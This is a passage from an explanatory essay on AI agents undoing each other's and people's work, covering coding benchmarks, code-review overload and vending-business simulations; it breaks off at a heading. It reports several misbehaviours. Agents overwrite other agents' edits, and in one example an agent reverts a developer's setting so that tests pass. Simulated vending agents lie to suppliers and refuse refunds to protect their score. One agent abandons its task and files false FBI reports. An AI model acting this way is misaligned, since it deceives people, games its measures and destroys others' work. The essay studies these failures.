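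The prompt may have encouraged this mistake. The second agent was told that another agent had already worked in the repository (the project's stored files and history) and that it should continue from the current files, but not that the other agent had a different request. A person with those instructions might also assume they were finishing someone else's incomplete job. Adding that the earlier edits served another request and had to keep working might have prevented many of the overwrites, but the researchers did not test this.

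The undoing had little effect on how often both requests succeeded. In four-turn runs on contradictory pairs, showing the history lowered Opus 4.8's success rate from 50% to 46% with one order of turns and from 54% to 52% with the other, a difference of one or two pairs. The undoing had more effect on whose request survived. In two-turn runs where agent B went last, showing the history raised B's success rate from 74% to 80% and lowered A's from 74% to 64%.

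The overwrite measure tracks exact text, so an agent that improves a function's style without changing what it does can still count as overwriting it. The overwrite rate therefore includes some harmless rewriting. But the first agent's request succeeded less often after overwrites, which suggests that many of them did real damage.

### Why messages help so little

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among agents that knew they were teammates. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same codebase. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. Some agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. The messages reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly raise the success rate.

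To find out why, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause:

- Expectation (42%). One agent explains what it is doing, and the other acts as if that work did not exist. In one run, agent B described where it would add some code, but agent A wrote its own part as if B's code would not be there.
- Commitment (32%). An agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing after the merge.
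- Communication (26%). The agents fail to exchange the information they need. One agent asked which of two approaches the other preferred and received no answer.

Fifty runs are too few for the exact shares to be reliable. Expectation failures come closest to working at cross-purposes, since an agent that breaks a promise may just have done its own job badly. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to expectation failures. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, and an agent working on a separate copy of the code can't check what its partner says it has written.

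Messages helped agents agree on where to edit more than on what to build. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Successful agents also mentioned more line numbers and file names. But in one case, two agents divided the lines between them without overlap and still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

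In ParallACT, the messages between Opus 4.8 agents were mostly relevant. In 59% of conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents reached a concrete agreement, such as what to name a function or who would edit it. But 61% of the runs with an agreement produced a merge conflict. Sometimes both agents edited the same function to carry out the agreed design, and slightly different variable names or quotation marks caused a conflict. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

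The agents also read many messages late or not at all. They had to run a command to check for messages, and they mostly did so at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read only about a fifth before making their first edit. But late reading can't fully explain why messages help so little, because CooperBench's harness put each message directly into the recipient's next input, and the agents still did not succeed more often.

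Success rose to 56% when each ParallACT agent also received the other's request. In 85% of these conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents assigned the disputed code to one of them, and conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Knowing the other request may not explain all of the improvement, because the prompt for this arrangement also told agents that their changes would be merged and that both requests had to work afterwards. The prompts for ordinary messaging included neither point.

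### How often does this happen in practice?

ParallACT and CooperBench can't show how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks for their potential to conflict. Xia and colleagues therefore looked for interference in tasks not designed to conflict. They started with 685 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) from Django, a web framework. They paired requests that edited at least one file in common, then kept 417 pairs in which the human-written changes merged cleanly and both tasks still made sense from the same starting point.

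A GPT-5-class model attempted the tasks with two harnesses, in 834 runs total. The researchers counted interference only when a test passed with each agent's change alone but failed after the merge, which happened in one run.

Their first results had shown much more interference because the grading was flawed. They had tested each separate change only with its own task's tests, but the merged code with both sets. If one change on its own broke a test for the other task, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like a conflict between the two changes. Most of the apparent interference disappeared once they ran the same tests every time and removed any edits that agents had made to the test files.

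The corrected figure probably understates the risk for agents whose work nobody has reviewed. In one batch of candidate pairs, the researchers rejected about 36% because the human changes conflicted line by line. The remaining pairs were therefore unusually compatible, though the 36% isn't a conflict rate for agents. Reviewers also had a chance to fix incompatibilities before accepting the later change. The total of 834 runs is exactly 417 pairs times two harnesses, so it seems to include runs where an agent failed at its own task. Those runs don't qualify for the interference analysis.

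Xia and colleagues also built 36 tasks around 12 of Django's helper functions, which other code calls. A script renamed a helper, added a required input or changed the type of its result, while an agent using GPT-5.5 wrote code for the old version. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs. This is unsurprising, because code that calls a function by its old name is bound to fail. Mediratta and colleagues cite this work as finding interference in most tasks, which is true only of the tasks built to produce it.

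The true frequency depends on how often one agent changes something that another is using, and Xia and colleagues argue that measuring this requires logs of parallel agents' work before anyone has reviewed or repaired it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of this kind in *AECP*, where they recorded how agents building a whole project together agreed to connect parts of the program. With Claude Opus 4.6, an automatic check found that in 54% of tasks, at least one submission broke such an agreement. Separate requests in a large, established codebase probably clash less often, because the parts of a new program depend heavily on each other.

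Preventing merge conflicts doesn't stop agents from writing incompatible code. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five agents edit one shared document at the same time. To claim a task, an agent wrote its name beside it, waited 50 milliseconds and checked that its name was still there. There were no merge failures in 600 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, half of which ran agents in parallel. But some of the code declared the same thing twice or used incompatible data types. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated that 5–10% had such problems, but the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all describe the same thing, so the study is better evidence that the problem persists than of how common it is.

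Even a low rate of conflict between pairs of agents can matter when many work at once, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of interfering, the chance of at least one conflict is 36% with ten agents and 85% with twenty. At one in 834, the rate from the reviewed Django pairs, the chances are 5% and 20%. In a small CooperBench test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

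### A precedent from ordinary automation

Programs can undo each other's work without using language models. The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, which Woods cited in his talk, began with a conflict between two copies of the same ordinary program. According to Amazon's report, one part of the system regularly produced plans listing the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. Several independent programs, called enactors, put these plans into effect. There was more than one in case an enactor failed.

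One enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, a faster enactor had already installed a much newer one. The slow enactor replaced the new plan with its old one. The faster enactor then ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left DynamoDB's regional address pointing nowhere. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

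Applying plans and deleting old ones are both useful, and each enactor was following its instructions, but their actions combined to cause the outage. The slow enactor relied on a check that was correct at first but outdated by the time it acted. Repeating the check at the moment of writing would have kept it from applying the old plan. A coding agent is in a similar position if it works for an hour on a copy of the codebase while other agents change the original. It can test its changes against the latest version of the code before merging them.

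### Comparing the remedies

Giving both requests to one agent worked best in ParallACT, but someone first has to notice that the requests overlap, and when two developers work separately, neither may know enough to notice. A coordinating agent that received both requests and passed each to a subagent solved 58% of contradictory pairs, nearly as many as the single agent, but used 58% more tokens.

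Having agents take turns is almost as effective. On contradictory pairs, one hand-off raised Opus 4.8's success from 16% to 54% and used about as many tokens as two agents unaware of each other. The open models averaged 60%, the same as a single agent given both requests, but 46% when the agents went in the opposite order. Adding more turns used more tokens without improving success.

Mediratta and colleagues consider turn-taking impractical for hundreds or thousands of agents. In a single queue, 100 tasks of 20 minutes each would take more than 33 hours. But only tasks that affect the same code have to wait for each other. If the tasks were split evenly across 25 independent parts of the codebase, 25 queues would finish in 80 minutes. It is hard to know in advance which parts are independent, because a change in one file can break code in another.

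In Xue and colleagues' system, a lead agent divides the project into modules and gives each module one owner, the agent responsible for its code. The owner records the module's functions and their inputs in a contract, and the harness creates placeholder versions of the functions so that other agents can start writing code that uses them. When the owner submits the module, the harness compares it with the contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If the owner changes the contract, the agents that rely on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

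Across five models and three benchmarks, the system's average test pass rate was 28.2% higher than that of a team using free-form messages. It was 10.6% higher than a single agent's, but the system used 46% more tokens. The lead agent also has the whole plan from the start, unlike two developers who make separate requests. The automatic check compares names, inputs and the form of results, so it could miss the outdated price in the cache example, where all of these are correct.

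Messages about completed changes are more useful than discussions of plans, at least when the messages are accurate. When Xia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a short description of the scripted change before it wrote code for the Django helpers, the code worked in 89 of 108 runs (82%). But the researchers generated the messages from the script, so every message was complete, correct and on time. An agent can't report a completed change until it has made it, so this remedy also requires one agent to wait or revise its work later.

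Repairing conflicts after the agents have finished is less promising on current evidence. When the agents were unaware of each other, the small merging model raised the open models' average success on contradictory pairs from 9% to 19%, but it made no significant difference for Opus 4.8. The merging model has only about half a billion parameters, and a capable coding agent given both requests and the merged code might do much better. The ParallACT experiments did not include such an agent.

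Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used to advise most developers against multi-agent systems, because parallel agents make small decisions about style and unusual cases that often clash. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, now recommends a limited form in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time changes the code. For example, a second agent can review the first one's work. According to Yan, Cognition's reviewer finds an average of two bugs per Devin pull request, and works best when it starts without the coding agent's history.

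This advice is consistent with ParallACT's results on turn-taking, but it comes from a company that sells these agents, and Yan reports no direct comparison with agents that write in parallel. Cognition also seems to make exceptions, since a manager agent in Devin can divide a large task among child agents and coordinate their work. Yan says manager agents wrongly assumed that they shared information with their child agents and did not pass messages between them by default, and that Cognition is still working on both problems.

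## How do agents and people come to work against each other?

People and agents can undo each other's work for the same reason two agents can. Each acts sensibly towards its own goal but misunderstands what the other is doing. The best-documented precedent is aviation, where pilots have shared control with automatic systems for decades.

In April 1994, an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan when the first officer accidentally selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots still meant to land, so they pushed the control column forward to lower the nose. The autopilot, set to climb, moved the large horizontal surface at the tail to raise the nose. Pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot in that mode. When the crew abandoned the landing, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

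The US aviation regulator later studied how flight crews interact with automated systems (FAA, 1996). *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* discusses whether such events show too much automation, human error or a breakdown in coordination between people and automation. A breakdown in coordination best describes Nagoya, because the pilots' inputs made sense for a landing while the autopilot's made sense for a climb.

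### Eighteen flights

Rayo and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of breakdown in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Their method, automation-centred process tracing, follows how mismatches develop and how people resolve them. At each stage, the analyst compares what the people were doing, what the machines were doing and what was happening to the aircraft. For Nagoya, this comparison would show that, well before the aircraft stalled, the crew were preparing to land while the autopilot was set to climb.

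Woods summarises findings that automated systems can constrain, counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation, and can hide a fault in another automated system. If a bad sensor reading makes the automatic throttle cut power during an approach, the autopilot keeps the aircraft on its path by raising the nose, so the path looks normal while the speed falls towards a stall. By the time the crew notices, the autopilot has put the aircraft into a state that is harder to recover from than the original fault. The two systems work at cross-purposes, and the autopilot's compensation hides the result, as in the first phase of decompensation.

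Crews also had trouble following how the automation was set up. They could not always tell whether a person or a system had authority over a function, and the automation could change its configuration without a clear indication. Safety systems added to the difficulty, since a missed warning could delay a diagnosis and a false one could prompt the wrong action. Some faults sped up events just when the crew needed time to think.

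Rayo and colleagues found that crews played a central part in resolving these problems, usually by reconfiguring the automation. But all eighteen cases involved abnormal operations, so they can't show how often automation interferes with crews on ordinary flights.

### When an agent undoes a person's edit

A coding agent and a developer can get into a similar conflict over a single line of code. Suppose a developer shortens a time limit from 30 seconds to 5 so that customers don't wait for a broken service. An agent working in the same folder has been told to make all the tests pass. One test now fails because it needs 12 seconds, so the agent changes the limit back to 30. The tests pass, but customers may again wait up to 30 seconds when the service is broken.

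The developer can cause the conflict too. If the developer renames a folder while an agent is using it, the agent may create a new folder with the old name and keep working there. The project then has two versions of the same files.

Someone who finds that an edit has disappeared needs to check the log, because the same result can have different causes.

| Cause | What the log shows | What would help |
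|---|---|---|
| The agent decided to undo the edit | It read the new version, then issued a call that removed the change | Telling the agent who made the edit and why |
| The agent worked from an old copy | It read the file before the edit and overwrote the whole file afterwards | Rejecting a write if the file has changed since the agent read it |
| The editing tool restored an old version | The file changed without a matching call from the model | Repairing the tool |

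In the forum thread *Cursor randomly reverts code without consent... recurring*, a user of the code editor Cursor described what seems to be a tool fault. According to a reply, it is a known issue that stopping or interrupting an agent can return files to an earlier state. The user had noticed the problem when several agents were running at once. Suggested workarounds include saving changes to Git often, especially before stopping an agent, and running only one agent at a time until Cursor fixes the problem. This is an ordinary error rather than a case of working at cross-purposes, because the tool malfunctioned and the model did not choose to remove anything.

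Developers can use instructions to guide the model's choices. A 2025 version of the instructions OpenAI publishes for its coding agent, Codex, tells the model not to revert changes it did not make unless the user asks, and to stop and ask if unexpected changes appear while it is working. This depends on the model recognising its own edits. If the harness compresses the history and the summary omits some of those edits, the model may confuse its own changes with someone else's.

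It is much less clear how often agents undo people's edits than how often they undo each other's. ParallACT measured overwriting only between agents. The rate for people's edits might be lower, because a person can explain an edit or object when it disappears, or higher, because people also make edits without announcing them.

### One level's target, another level's work

An agent can do what its user wants and still make work for the people responsible for the whole product. In most software teams, a second person reviews each pull request before it becomes part of the program. When an agent helps authors write more pull requests, reviewers have more to read.

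He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined what happened when a mid-sized software company made output the target, using records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. That number had nearly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written with AI.

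The researchers estimated AI's contribution by comparing each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then correcting for changes in the output of colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14, while those colleagues go from 10 to 11. The colleagues' 10% rise suggests how much the developer's output would have grown anyway, so the estimated effect of AI is a rise of about 27% (1.4 / 1.1 ≈ 1.27).

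By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. It reached 1.5 times the earlier level under a strict correction for company-wide changes in each month. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. For example, a busy project might lead someone both to adopt AI and to submit more work. The company also put no limit on AI use and encouraged experiments, so the gain is likely to be smaller elsewhere.

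The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. More and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals with no comment. The company's target counted each merged pull request as a success but did not reflect the reviewing it required or the shift of much of that work from people to software.

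Authors who met the target therefore reduced their colleagues' spare capacity, which is how the theory of graceful extensibility describes working at cross-purposes. This diagnosis may not always fit, because the number of pull requests doesn't show how many hours people spent on them. A reviewer who approves twice as many changes but spends half as long on each works the same hours as before. The program then gets less scrutiny, and mistakes are more likely to reach anyone who relied on the review to catch them.

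### Reviewers' attention as a shared pasture

Reviewers' time is a shared resource, like the herders' grass. If ten developers each submit 10 pull requests and spend 5 hours reviewing every week, the team has 50 hours for 100 pull requests, or 30 minutes for each. When one developer has an agent write an extra one, the time available for each of the others falls by about 18 seconds. That developer gets full credit for the extra work, while 90% of the lost time comes from colleagues' pull requests, so adding another always looks worthwhile. But if all ten developers double their output, each pull request gets only 15 minutes, including the ones that needed 30.

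Public records show a decline in human attention that is consistent with this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use. Those pull requests were less likely to be formally reviewed by someone other than the author, and the median gap was 8.1 percentage points. For developers whom the paper classes as fleet operators, a name that suggests people running many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

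Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. We would expect this if reviewers were splitting limited attention across all pull requests. But the measure also falls when changes get larger. Six comments on 300 lines is 20 per thousand, and six on 1,200 lines is 5, though the reviewer may have worked just as hard. Some of the pull requests classed as human may also contain AI-written code that left no trace. The fall in comments is therefore weaker evidence of overload than the doubling of each reviewer's load in He and colleagues' study.

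*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and 2,590 responses from others surveyed afterwards, in July and August 2026. Developers described large and frequent pull requests, pressure to be productive, and authors who took too little responsibility for what they submitted. Some reviewers got tired and reviewed less carefully, or skipped the review.

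In one part of the survey, 322 people compared reviewing code now with reviewing it before AI. Of these, 71% said their work had shifted towards questions of design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Some welcomed this because AI had already removed many small errors. But 56% said they spent more effort checking that a pull request solved the right problem, and 44% said authors discussed designs with them less in advance (20% disagreed). The paper's text gives 56% and 15% for the question about discussing designs, but its table lists those figures for the question about the right problem. Reviewers may now have to work out a design from finished code when a short conversation with the author used to settle it.

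Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable responses, and those with complaints may have been more willing to answer. The survey is therefore better evidence of which difficulties reviewers have than of how common they are.

### Was the extra output worth it?

He and colleagues' results give some reason to think so. The added pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more features and bug fixes, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging. If lighter review had let through many serious faults, at least one of these should have risen.

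Neither measure captures every harm. A developer reverses a change only after noticing something wrong with it, and some faults take longer than a few months to appear. Review also helps people learn from each other's code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, half of respondents said review had become less valuable for learning new approaches, while 28% disagreed. And a count of merged pull requests doesn't measure whether customers wanted the new features. On balance, the company got a lot more software without an obvious fall in quality, but it's too early to say how much harm the missing scrutiny will do.

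The flat measures also fit the first phase of decompensation. Quick approvals keep the work moving but leave reviewers little room to respond if a batch of difficult changes arrives. The study does not show that the second phase followed. A company could look for early signs by having someone thoroughly review a random sample of approved changes and count the problems the first reviewer missed.

### When anyone can submit

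Open-source projects are more exposed than companies, because strangers can send them work and volunteers have to deal with it. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program used on a huge number of devices. In July 2025 he wrote that about a fifth of the security reports the project had received that year were AI-generated "slop", and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Maintainers may need hours to establish that a plausible report generated in minutes is wrong.

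Curl used to pay for valid reports, which gave people a reason to submit doubtful ones in case they were accepted. It stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Most people who submitted bad reports failed to achieve even their own goal, so this is a clearer case of a depleted commons than of two units that each succeed at their own goals.

AI-assisted submissions can also be well worth a maintainer's time. Later in 2025, curl's developers fixed dozens of bugs from a list that a security researcher had compiled using AI tools, though these reports also took time to check.

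### Making intentions visible

If an agent shows what it is about to do, people can object before a conflict occurs. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that designers should focus on how an aircraft's interface conveys what the automation is doing, even when it is working as designed. The crew should know the automation's current targets, its limits in reaching them, whether it is approaching a boundary, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. A coding agent might show its task, the files it plans to change, its assumptions and its remaining budget. In the earlier example, the developer could have stepped in if the agent had displayed "I am about to raise the time limit to 30 seconds because a test failed."

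More explanation doesn't always help. Woods cites research in which AI assistance helped or hurt depending on the difficulty of the problem, and the AI's explanations did not improve joint performance. A list of planned edits is easier to act on than a general explanation of an answer, but it still takes time to read. Woods also notes that diagrams of what a group of agents will do next exist only as custom examples, and that there are no tools for them that would work for large systems.

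### Settling who decides

People and agents also need to know who has the final say over each part of the work. In *Crew Awareness of & Authority Over Systems Affecting Flight Path & Energy* (2025), the pilots' federation IFALPA wants pilots to be able to override or disengage automated systems instantly and to keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. IFALPA represents pilots, so it has an interest in their keeping that authority, but the accident at Nagoya shows why an override has to work in every mode.

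Agents need an instant stop, but it may not be enough. The Cursor fault occurred when someone interrupted an agent, so using the override could destroy work. Stopping midway can also leave a system unusable, as with the half-converted shop database. A safer stop would immediately block new actions, save the current state, and list what the agent has left unfinished. A person could then decide whether to complete the change or undo it.

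In everyday coding, dividing the files between the developer and the agent may prevent many conflicts. For example, the developer might own the settings files, while the agent can edit the tests but has to ask before changing a setting. This causes little delay when the parts are separate, but it works less well when a fix requires changes to both, because the agent then has to wait for an answer.

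Organisations disagree about who should decide whether code is ready. Newman and colleagues contrast StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to agents forbid human review, with the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP, which require it for every pull request. Giving people this authority doesn't ensure that they have time to use it. If reviewers approve most changes without reading them, they remain responsible, but the agents effectively decide whether the code is ready.

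### Pausing to compare plans

An agent can pause at intervals to confirm that its plan still fits what people are doing, but every pause uses attention the team is trying to save. If a developer runs six agents, and each stops every 20 minutes to ask a question that takes 3 minutes to answer, the developer spends 54 minutes of every hour answering questions.

It makes more sense to pause when something relevant has changed. The harness can compare each file with the version the agent last read and pause the agent only if they differ. The agent can then read the new version and continue if the change doesn't affect its task. It needs to ask the person only if their edit conflicts with its instructions, as with the time limit. This wouldn't catch a change of plan that the person hasn't written down, so a long task may still need one or two scheduled conversations.

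### Limiting what reaches reviewers

A team can protect its reviewers from a backlog by limiting how many pull requests each author can have open at once and how large each one can be. This works better than limiting the number of pull requests per week, which authors can easily evade by making each one larger. Suppose the ten developers above can each have three pull requests awaiting review, and they complete 100 reviews a week, or 20 per working day. At most 30 are waiting, so the average wait is no more than about a day and a half. Without a limit, if they submit 200 a week and still review 100 properly, 400 will be waiting after four weeks, and reviewing those would take another four weeks.

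The limit will delay some valuable work, so an urgent security fix should be able to skip the queue. But the delay also gives authors a reason to help with reviewing and to submit their most useful work first, since a low-value pull request now uses one of their own places in the queue instead of everybody's time.

Adding an AI reviewer is more popular, and developers in Newman and colleagues' study reported that it helped with quality and speed. Yet people who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The tools may still help, since the people with the most to review may also be the most likely to adopt them, but the result suggests that a company shouldn't count on them alone to solve the problem.

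Reviewers gave the highest ratings to support from their organisation and to moving work back to authors. For example, Newman and colleagues recommend that authors get an AI review and fix what it finds before asking a colleague to look. Authors then do more of the work that each extra submission creates. However, the reviewers who gave these ratings would benefit from the change, and the ratings don't measure how many faults it prevents or how many hours it saves. A company could measure both by requiring the AI review in half of its teams, then comparing reviewers' time and later faults between the two halves.

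## What do the patterns explain in a long business simulation?

An agent that runs a small business has to deal with the results of its own earlier decisions, so each of the three patterns can appear in a single long run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates such a business, in which an agent operates one vending machine.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for products and wholesalers online, orders by email, and can check its storage and bank balance. A sub-agent, which stands in for a person or robot on site, fills the machine, sets prices and collects cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies and gives each product a typical price, a normal level of sales and a sensitivity to price changes. A formula then adjusts sales for the weekday, season and weather.

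The harness shows the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though the agent can save older information in notes and databases. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, or 5 to 10 hours of real time, and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

None of the individual jobs is hard. A person with no preparation finished a five-hour session with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models tested, averaged $2,218 over five runs. Only three of those runs made money, and the worst ended with $476 and no sales. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within a few days. All these models are now very old.

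### Eighteen days with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. Its trouble began when the agent assumed that an order was in storage as soon as the supplier's expected delivery date came, although deliveries could arrive later in the day. When it told the sub-agent to fill the machine, the sub-agent returned an error because the goods weren't there. The agent only had to wait for the email announcing the delivery.

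It also misread the rules to mean that the business would fail after ten days without a sale, when the real limit was ten days of unpaid fees.

| Message | What the agent did | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | Searched for emergency contacts | The simulation had no support team |
| 193 | Emailed an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure | The agent had tried to fill the machine before its order arrived |
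| 245 | Announced that the business would close within 24 hours | It had enough money to pay the fee for months |
| 311 | Reported the $2 fee as an unauthorised charge | The closure notice had no effect, so the fee continued |
| 359 | Reported a cybercrime to the FBI | The charge was the ordinary fee |
| 391 | Refused to continue because the business was "dead" | The business was still open |

The later messages were incoherent. The agent wrote an imitation crime database entry, then a notice that the laws of physics made the business impossible. By message 471 it was stating that it was silent. The harness kept sending reminders to use its tools until the run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply. Nearly two thirds of the messages came after the refusal.

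At message 411, the agent reported $24 in losses and $476 in remaining funds. The $476 matches the lowest final score among Sonnet's runs and would have paid the daily fee for another 238 days.

### Applying the three tests

The agent's meltdown in this run doesn't by itself establish decompensation, in which extra effort keeps results normal for a time, until capacity runs out. The machine never sold anything, so there was no period of successful compensation. The original problem was that the agent tried to use goods before they had arrived, and it would have resolved itself. The agent also had capacity left when it refused to continue. It had used about 5% of its money, by its own count, and a fifth of the messages allowed.

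The agent kept believing that the goods had arrived and that the business had closed, even after the sub-agent's error and the daily fee showed otherwise. It treated the error as a system failure and the fee as theft, explaining away discrepant evidence in the way Woods and Branlat describe. But the run doesn't meet the strict definition of getting stuck, because acting on these beliefs had never worked. In one respect the agent did the opposite, giving up on filling the machine when that would have worked once the goods arrived.

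The harness comes closer to getting stuck, in the cruder way that Woods and Branlat describe for automation. It sent the same reminder whenever a reply contained no tool call, and kept sending it long after it stopped having any effect.

The run doesn't meet the test for working at cross-purposes either. The sub-agent did its job by reporting the error, and its report should have helped the main agent. The reminders and the refusals conflicted, but neither achieved anything, and the test requires two units that each succeed by their own measure.

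Runs that failed later are better candidates for decompensation. Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average. If it and the other models were decompensating, their effort should have risen before sales stopped, but their daily tool use fell, partly because fewer runs were still going. Even so, o3-mini had long stretches with hardly any tool calls, and its net worth dropped during one of them, around day 150. It looks more like an agent that had stopped working than one working harder to keep up.

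When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini $2,500 instead of $500, it sold only slightly more, and the results varied so much that the increase may have been due to chance.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents derailed when their history reached the 30,000-token limit. For each of nine models, they compared the average day the history filled up with the average day sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its history filled up. Across the models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167.

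That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its history until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that a full history causes failure. Runs had a limit on messages, not days, so a model that sent many messages each day would both fill its history and reach the end of its run in fewer days.

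Sonnet's 51-day gap between filling its history and failing is better evidence. The input stops growing once the history is full, so growing input can't be the only cause of these collapses.

Lost information is still a possible cause. When the history is full, the harness drops old text to make room for new text. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen et al.) distinguishes how much text a model can read at once from whether a system keeps information over time, and an agent can have trouble keeping information long after its input has stopped growing. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notes every day but never read the notes again. Longer input may also hurt performance, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

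### Newer models and a harder test

Andon Labs has since replaced the benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is its final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The best agents now make a lot of money in the simulation. By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results. Andon Labs found that the top models used tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. This is evidence against both phases of decompensation, although a count of tool calls doesn't measure how hard each problem was. The final balance is even less informative. *AutoVend*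 (2026), a newer benchmark with several vending sites, argues that final outcomes in general reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

Some weaker results involve too much or too little trust. GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claude Fable 5.2 trusted too little. It recognised the benchmark, recalled details from the original paper, and suspected that supplier closures and customer complaints were traps. Its orders were too small for wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more for the same goods. 新智元 reports that it came twelfth, with $9,628, though Andon Labs considers its caution only part of the reason. The same model led a general index of AI capability that month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits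 Cyber Model*.

Fable's suspicion doesn't count as getting stuck, because Fable brought it into the run and hadn't succeeded with it earlier in the run. The suspicion was also partly right, since the benchmark includes dishonest suppliers.

Newer agents also make money by cheating. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an agent that refused to refund a defective product because doing so would lower the final score.

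Such behaviour serves the agent's goal and harms someone else, so it may seem to be working at cross-purposes. But under the instructions, only an agent's bank balance counts, so the problem is mainly with the goal. The label is also of little use in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. This hurt its rivals but benefited customers, and an operator who wants competition has no reason to synchronise the agents.

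### A real shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran a real shop, which began as a small fridge in the company's San Francisco office. Customers sent requests through the messaging service Slack, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first phase. According to the instructions that the programmer Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

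Claudius lost money. It priced tungsten cubes without finding out what they cost and sold them at a loss. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. Anthropic reports that when one employee pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

This resembles getting stuck, because the agent accepted the evidence and then went back to its old behaviour. But the discounts had never helped it make a profit, so this case fails the same test as the Sonnet run. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. Forgetting may also have contributed, since the shop's full history was too long for the model's input.

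Claudius also had a brief meltdown that none of the three patterns explains. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then noticed that it was April Fools' Day, and its notes recorded a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it as a joke. After that it returned to normal work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

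### Adding a manager

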